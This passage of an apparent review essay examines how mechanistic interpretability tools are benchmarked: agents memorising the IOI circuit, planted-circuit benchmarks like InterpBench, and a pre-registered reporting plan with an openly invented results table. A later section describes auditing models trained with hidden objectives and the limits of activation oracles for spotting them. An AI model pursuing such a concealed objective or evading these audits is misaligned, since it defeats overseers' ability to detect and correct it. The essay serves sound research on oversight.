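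Claude's guess about where these steps happen was much worse. It put the early, middle and late heads in layers 0–3, 4–7 and 8–11, which fits a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 small. The published heads are in layers 1 to 29 of LLaMA-7B. The question hadn't named a model, so Claude may have assumed the kind most circuit papers study. Haklay and colleagues point out that the literature covers only a small set of behaviours, which leaves few plausible explanations and makes a correct guess more likely.

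Memorisation will probably get worse as models train on newer papers. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that this contamination most affects benchmarks that ask agents to reproduce published work, because the target papers are very likely in the training data. The appendix to Haklay and colleagues' paper lists the heads and roles for all six circuits, so later models may be able to recite the other five.

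### Scrambling the evidence

To see whether Claude was using the experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them on the IOI task:

result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

The shuffled result contains the same numbers in a random order, so, for example, a head's attention weights end up on the wrong tokens. The system receives the real result at α = 0 and only the shuffled one at α = 1. If Claude were working purely from memory, α would make no difference.

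Both the agent and the one-shot baseline did nearly as well as usual up to about α = 0.7, then got much worse. The drop shows that the results affected their answers. But their good performance at lower values could have come from memory or from finding the real pattern despite the noise.

An invented example shows how the pattern could survive. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.6 of its attention, and shuffling moves that weight to a random word, leaving "Mary" with almost none. At α = 0.6, the system sees about 0.24 on "Mary" and 0.36 on the random word. A single prompt would be misleading, but over ten prompts the random word keeps changing while the right name always gets a sizable share. Claude could notice this without having read the IOI paper.

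The drop above 0.7 doesn't rule out memory either. Claude might remember the published role but abandon it when the results clearly contradict it, or use its memory to interpret partly readable results. Haklay and colleagues ran the experiment only on IOI, so the role of memory remains unsettled. Running the same experiment on a circuit Claude hasn't memorised would help. If performance there also held up until 0.7, we wouldn't need memory to explain the IOI result, but if it fell much sooner, memory would be a more likely explanation.

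### When the answer key is doubtful

The published IOI circuit is known to have gaps, and some of the other answer keys have questionable labels. In Pythia-160M, the published analysis labels head 2.6 a previous-token head, but the agent didn't consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An agent could therefore have good reasons to describe the head differently, and the judge would still count that as an error. The label may still be correct for IOI sentences, which are a much narrower set of prompts.

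The problem is larger for entity tracking. The published account labels 40 heads as value fetchers, which are supposed to attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested them on 500 examples. Head 15.5 attended most to the right object 90 percent of the time, but head 14.13 did so only 2 percent of the time. Only 12 of the 40 heads met this standard in more than half of the examples. The standard is demanding when a prompt lists several objects, and a head can contribute without meeting it. Still, a single description is unlikely to fit all 40 heads well, and an agent that noticed the differences could lose points for it.

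### Swapping weights between heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test of the agent's groups that doesn't need a published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swap the query and key weights, which control attention, separately from the value and output weights, which control what the head writes. The distance between heads a and b is

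d(a, b) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after each swap. Like the KL divergence, it is 0 when the predictions are identical. Haklay and colleagues used 40 prompts to measure the distance between every pair of heads in a circuit.

They then scored each set of groups with the silhouette score. For a single head, this is

s = (y − x) / max(x, y)

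where x is the head's average distance to the rest of its own group and y is its average distance to the nearest other group. If x is 0.2 and y is 0.3, s is 0.33. The average over all heads is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and negative when heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean (best) | One-shot, mean (best) | Correlation with agreement |
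|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

The last column shows whether groups with higher silhouette scores also agree more with the published groups. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Greater-than isn't in the table because the test covers only attention heads, and all the heads in that circuit belong to one group.

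The published groups beat random ones on all five circuits, so the measure detects some real structure. But their scores are low on a scale that goes up to 1, and the score for coloured objects is barely above zero. On acronyms, the best groups from both systems beat the published ones. This may only be luck, because these are the best of many runs on a circuit with eight heads.

The correlation is strongest for IOI in GPT-2 small and almost zero for IOI in Pythia-160M. If Haklay and colleagues had tested their measure only on the GPT-2 small circuit, the usual one, it would have looked far more reliable than it is. The correlation is also an awkward way to validate the measure, because it relies on the published groups that the measure is meant to replace.

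A good silhouette score doesn't mean the explanation is right. An agent could put the three name movers in one group, describe them as heads that track verbs, and score as well as an agent that described them correctly. Two heads might also seem interchangeable because neither matters much on the test prompts, or because backup heads compensate for the swap. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept. For now, it may be most useful for choosing the most coherent groups from several runs of the same agent.

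### Do later agents still rely on these circuits?

Some work from 2026 still relies on published circuits. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which came out a month before Haklay and colleagues' paper, had an agent replicate ten known results, including IOI, greater-than and induction. A second agent then checked the work by reading and rerunning the code. On IOI, the first agent wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, but its circuit kept −4.2 percent of the model's performance, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong name.

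Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion. That is plausible, but their instructions to the agent also stated the hypothesis, so it could have known what to conclude without remembering the paper. In either case, a judge that compared only the conclusions would have missed the failure. Checking the code and results is more informative. Across 30 projects, the checking agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified, and 51 that the experts had missed.

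Khadka's pruning policy, MechRL, avoids memorisation because it isn't a language model and wasn't trained on papers. But Khadka still checked its circuits against published components, and reports using GPT-2 small because these were available for comparison.

Other projects have moved on from GPT-2 circuits but still use published work or expert choices as a standard. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) present an agent system that looks for new mechanisms, such as heads in Pythia that track what another person believes. To measure how reliably it runs experiments, they had it reproduce 16 existing papers. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) have agents search 131,072 features in Gemma-2 9B for the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent scored 65.8, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. The score depends on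 how the feature behaves, so an agent can do well with a different feature from the expert's.

Researchers can also create problems that have no published answer. *Bench the Weights* (2026) changes a network's weights and asks an agent to find and reverse the change. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. It leaves out two IOI tasks from the same collection because an agent might have memorised the answers, a concern for which it cites Haklay and colleagues.

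On these circuits, experiments did improve the explanations. When Khan and colleagues removed the stage in which their agent tests its hypotheses, the share of tasks it described correctly fell by 3 to 14 percentage points with the three strongest models. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) also found that an agent's descriptions of single features and neurons were better than one-shot descriptions. The tie that Haklay and colleagues found may therefore be specific to their agent or their tasks.

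An agent can still guess when the circuit is unfamiliar. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It described 77 percent of the tasks correctly, the same as their own agent, but it ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

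They then tried their agent on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, from a paper published after the models' training data ended. On the small transformers, Gemini 3.1 Pro had described 83 percent of the tasks correctly, compared with 75 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63 percent for GPT-5.4. On the Llama circuit, Gemini explained only one of the ten components correctly, while Claude explained eight and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini often treated components as causes of the answer when their activity only correlated with it. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that replacing IOI with other simple circuits may not be enough to show which agent will work best on a real language model.

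## What other tests are available, and what are their weaknesses?

Researchers inferred the published circuits from trained models, so they can't be sure those circuits are correct when they use them to test a tool. One alternative is to build a model that contains a known circuit. Another is to test whether a tool helps someone predict, debug or change what a model does. These tests avoid some of the problems with IOI, but their designers still choose which circuits or tasks to include.

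### Writing the circuit first

In 2023 Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, which turns a program written in RASP into a transformer without any training. RASP is a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Some operations work on a single token position, as an MLP does, and others gather values from several positions, as an attention head does.

The program frac_prevs, for example, calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "a x b x", the answers at the four positions are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to the current position.

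Tracr gives each variable in the program its own dimensions in the residual stream. It works out which steps depend on which, assigns each step to a layer, and calculates the weights directly. For frac_prevs, an MLP reads the token and writes the mark. An attention head in a later layer then averages the marks by attending equally to every position so far. Every nonzero weight has a known purpose, so the circuit is known with certainty.

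Training doesn't produce models like Tracr's. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of a Tracr model's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. A method that selected every component with nonzero weights would do very well on Tracr models but be useless on GPT-2 small.

### Training a model to keep a circuit

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to follow known programs, and released 86 of them as InterpBench. They assign each step of a program to a particular head or MLP in a new transformer. During training they patch activations from one input into another, in both the program and the transformer, and penalise two kinds of mismatch:

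interchange loss = Σ Loss(P(b, V ← s), T(b, V′ ← s))

strictness loss = Σ Loss(y_b, T(b, U ← s))

Here P is the program, T is the transformer, b is the normal input and s is another input. V is a step of the program, V′ is the component assigned to that step, and V ← s means that V takes the value it would have on s. U is a component with no assigned step, and y_b is the correct answer for b. The interchange loss trains each assigned component to carry out its step. The strictness loss trains the transformer so that patching any other component does not change the answer.

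Without the strictness loss, components outside the intended circuit can affect the output in ways that cancel out. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned component does this correctly, but one spare component adds x to the output and another subtracts it. The transformer always gives the right answer and the interchange loss is zero. But patching either spare component changes the output, so the intended circuit isn't the whole circuit. Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the intended circuit affected the output in transformers trained without the strictness loss, but had little effect in those trained with it.

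The result is closer to a natural model. In the frac_prevs example, one MLP's weights have nearly the same distribution as in a normally trained transformer. But the circuit is known only for certain ablations. The strictness loss doesn't penalize components outside the circuit for contributing a constant amount, because patching doesn't change a constant. When Gupta and colleagues set those components to zero instead, some of them mattered. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers distrust zero ablation.

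Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare how well discovery methods separated the planted edges from the rest. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 percent of the time. Conmy and colleagues had found the two methods about equally good when they graded them mostly against circuits found by hand. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the two are equally good, but a test on 16 small models could easily miss a modest difference.

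Plain EAP did badly, possibly because it relies on gradients, and training the models until they passed every validation check left them with very small ones. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on InterpBench won't work on leading models either. That is doubtful, since EAP was among the best methods on IOI and arithmetic in Llama. However, the Llama scores measure faithfulness, while InterpBench tests whether a method finds particular edges.

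### Who chooses the planted circuits?

When a model has a planted circuit, as in InterpBench, researchers know which edges are wrong. If a method picks a component outside that circuit, it is almost certainly a mistake. Researchers can't be as sure with GPT-2 small, because a component outside the published IOI circuit may be a real part of the circuit that was missed.

But programmers write short, tidy programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs in InterpBench, another collection supplied 59, and the last model has a hand-specified IOI circuit. Each model performs only one task. None of them works like the arithmetic mechanism that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama, where thousands of neurons each shift the answer slightly in the right direction. Researchers could deliberately plant many overlapping rules, but they would first need to know what rules natural models contain and how they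 overlap.

The planted IOI circuit is also simpler than the published one. It has a duplicate-token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover, in a model with six layers of four heads each. It leaves out the backup heads and negative name movers, which had exposed weaknesses in researchers' methods.

Adding planted circuits hasn't ended benchmarks' reliance on IOI either. In the main circuit table of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, five of the 12 columns are IOI, four in ordinary language models and one in a model with a planted circuit. The four ordinary columns are useful because they show what happens when only the model changes. But counting how many columns a method wins gives IOI 42 percent of the weight, and the planted column can't serve as an independent check on the other four.

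### Does the tool help anyone do anything?

Other tests, such as reproducing a model's errors and swapping weights between heads, don't require knowing the right circuit because they compare an explanation with the model itself. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to go further and judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They object to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other. A method for changing a model's behaviour should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work in more than one setting, and leave unrelated abilities intact.

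By this standard, circuit research has mostly been groundwork. Orgad and colleagues put the IOI and ACDC papers among work that recommends no specific action, though they consider such work essential. They do credit induction heads with a practical result. State-space models, an alternative to transformers, lacked a comparable mechanism for in-context learning, and this gap influenced the design of Mamba, a newer state-space model. Research on an easy behaviour in small models was therefore useful for a quite different architecture. This example is less informative about discovery algorithms, because researchers had worked out induction heads before those algorithms existed.

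*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes the kind of comparison that Orgad and colleagues recommend. It tests methods for steering a model to write about a chosen concept and for detecting whether a concept is present. In Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, prompting was best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was to take the average activation on texts with the concept and subtract the average on texts without it. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had adopted to find concepts inside models, were not competitive on either task.

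Researchers could have kept comparing autoencoders with each other without learning this. But such tests have limits. Prompting did best at steering but explains nothing about how the model works, so a tool could steer less well than prompting and still give a better account of the mechanism.

Even a successful intervention supports only a narrow claim about the mechanism. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a researcher changes some activations and the model starts refusing, she has shown that the change affects refusal on the prompts she tested, but not that she has found the refusal mechanism or that the change will work against a new kind of attack. Ablating a circuit has the same limit, since other circuits may explain the behaviour equally well.

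AxBench doesn't cover circuit discovery, so its results don't show whether ACDC or EAP-IG is useful. A fair test would need a practical task that a circuit might help with, such as predicting failures. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that GPT-2 small would make more mistakes when the right name was repeated, but anyone who suspected that the model avoids repeated names could have predicted this without looking inside it. Fixing failures is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues replaced information about the object and so corrected many of the IOI errors they had traced. That repair would be useful in Orgad and colleagues' sense only if it worked better than a simple method, such as fine-tuning the model on sentences it gets wrong.

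### Finding a hidden objective

Auditing exercises come closer to what safety researchers want from interpretability. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. They used sparse autoencoders, but also tested the model's behaviour with prompts and searched its training data.

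An audit has a definite answer that the auditors don't know in advance. This makes it a much better test than IOI of whether a tool can find something unexpected, because in IOI the behaviour is given from the start. Auditors also can't start with most circuit discovery methods, because these need matched prompts for a behaviour that someone has already noticed.

Recent audits have tested tools that describe activations in words. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* introduces language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and evaluates them on four auditing tasks, such as uncovering secret knowledge or misalignment added by fine-tuning. However, an oracle can succeed without explaining the other model's computation. If the activations reveal enough of the surrounding text, the oracle can reconstruct that text and infer the answer from it, as it could from the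 prompt. Oracles' answers also contain made-up details or are too general to be proved false.

An audit's results also depend on how researchers score it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares activation oracles with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which tokens it favours there. A language model judges how relevant the oracle's description is to the planted quirk, while the logit lens's score is the probability on relevant tokens among the top 100. Each tool runs at two or three layers, following an earlier study, and only the best layer counts. Using the best layer is a reasonable way to test whether the information is present, but a real auditor doesn't know the quirk, so she can't tell which layer gave the best reading.

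One version of the test also compares the altered model with the model before fine-tuning. This can make planted objectives easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text. An agent with access to those traces identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as baseline agents that could only prompt the model, and did over 30 times better on specific details. But a harmful objective that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace, and there might be no clean earlier model to compare with. Planted objectives may therefore be unrepresentative in much the same way as IOI.

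### Reading intermediate steps

WorkspaceBench, released in 2026, tests the same kind of tool more directly. Its 3,356 questions, in 27 groups covering subjects that include safety and logical reasoning, test how well a tool can read the variables a model computes on the way to an answer. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a variable would be "Texas".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models keep a small set of representations that they can report and use in reasoning, in addition to a much larger amount of automatic processing. The paper's tool, the J-lens, resembles the logit lens but first translates an intermediate activation into the form that the final layer uses.

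There is good reason to expect such tools to work on many behaviours. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that if a model computes something in several steps, the intermediate results have to pass through the residual stream, the bottleneck between layers. A researcher can look for them there without a compact circuit. A large set of questions can also cover far more behaviours than anyone could trace by hand.

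Finding "Texas" in the activations doesn't show how the model got from Dallas to Texas, or whether it used the result. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) makes the second point and describes how to check by swapping the concept for an alternative and seeing what happens downstream. Tools that only read activations can't make this swap, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats them as a separate family.

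Whoever writes the answer key also has to decide which intermediate steps the model takes, and will naturally think of the steps they would take themselves. For 36 + 59, they might expect a carried 1, so a tool that reported the route Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be marked wrong. Question writers can avoid this by checking each step with an intervention, but that again requires much of the labour of circuit research.

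A benchmark of workspace questions may miss automatic behaviour altogether. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, Gurnee and colleagues concede that a model might carry out well-practised misaligned behaviour without using the workspace. Such a benchmark would favour deliberate reasoning, just as IOI favours copying.

### A reporting plan for a new method

Every test has some bias, so a team should report its results in a way that shows readers how far they extend. Suppose a team develops a new circuit discovery method, M, on IOI in GPT-2 small, where runs are quick and the known heads help them find bugs. They use several sentence templates and tune M there as much as they like.

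Before running anything else, the team then freezes and publishes the code, the settings, the ablation, the number of prompts, the list of tests and the result that would count as a failure. A setting can be a rule, such as keeping 1 percent of the edges, as long as the team doesn't adjust the rule after seeing results. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) used a similar procedure on small custom-built models. The researchers fixed the test questions, the intervention site and the measures before evaluating four main models. They then trained four more models under a plan fixed before training, and got the same verdicts.

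M's team picks tests that change the task alone, the model alone, and both. They include country capitals because both methods in Khadka's comparison failed there, so a success would be informative. They run EAP-IG with frozen settings as a baseline, and M a second time with settings retuned for each test. They decide in advance that M fails if its frozen version is more than 0.05 behind EAP-IG on CMD, where lower is better. All the scores in this table are invented:

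| Test | What changed | M, frozen | M, retuned | EAP-IG, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Nothing | 0.02 | – | 0.03 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Task | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Country capitals, GPT-2 small | Task | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Model | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | Both | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1 | Both | Did not finish | Not run | 0.20 |

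A reader who saw only the top two rows would conclude that M is as good as EAP-IG. The full table shows that M fails four of the five new tests, and the results suggest some reasons. Retuning fixes the problem on IOI in Qwen, so M can work in that model once someone finds the right settings. Retuning barely helps on MCQA in the same model, which suggests that the task is the cause. The table includes the unfinished run because a method that is too slow for Llama is no use to someone studying Llama.

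The team should also report faithfulness for small circuits, because CMD mostly reflects large ones. In addition, they should report the share of the model's errors that each circuit reproduces. If they want to claim that M helps people debug models, they need a separate test that compares it with a simple baseline.

The minimum test is to try a method on one model family other than the one it was developed on. Methods developed on newer models can also do unexpectedly badly on GPT-2. The J-lens was developed on recent models, and others have replicated its main results on Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a small experiment posted on a forum, found that it did worse than the older logit lens in all 11 layers tested. The experiment fitted the lens on at most 150 sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original work, so the poor result may be due to limited data rather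 than the method, but it is still relevant to anyone who wants to use the J-lens on GPT-2.

Computing time depends mostly on the largest model. Suppose M takes ten minutes for one search in GPT-2 small, and the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A search would take about 43 minutes in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen and 11 hours in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. With three searches per new test, each using a different sample of prompts, the frozen runs would take about 5 hours for GPT-2 and Qwen together and 34 for Llama. Trying ten settings on each of the four smaller tests would add 18 hours, for a total of about 57. A team without enough compute for Llama could stop at Qwen, which would take 23 hours in total and be enough to catch failures like those of exact edge patching and IPE. For methods that test edges one at a time, computing time would grow faster, since larger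 models also have more edges.

Staff time may cost more than computing. The prompts for these five tests already exist, but someone has to write new matched pairs for a behaviour that nobody has studied. Wider testing also hurts the team's chances of publication. Orgad and colleagues complain that papers can be accepted for novelty alone, and a table with four failures will look worse to a reviewer than two good rows from GPT-2.

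The plan also uses up its tests, because once M's failures on MCQA are public, the next team will know about them when it designs its method, and MCQA will become another development task. Teams in the 2025 shared task have already tuned their methods on it. A frozen test is only meaningful if somebody keeps preparing new tasks and keeps some of them private.
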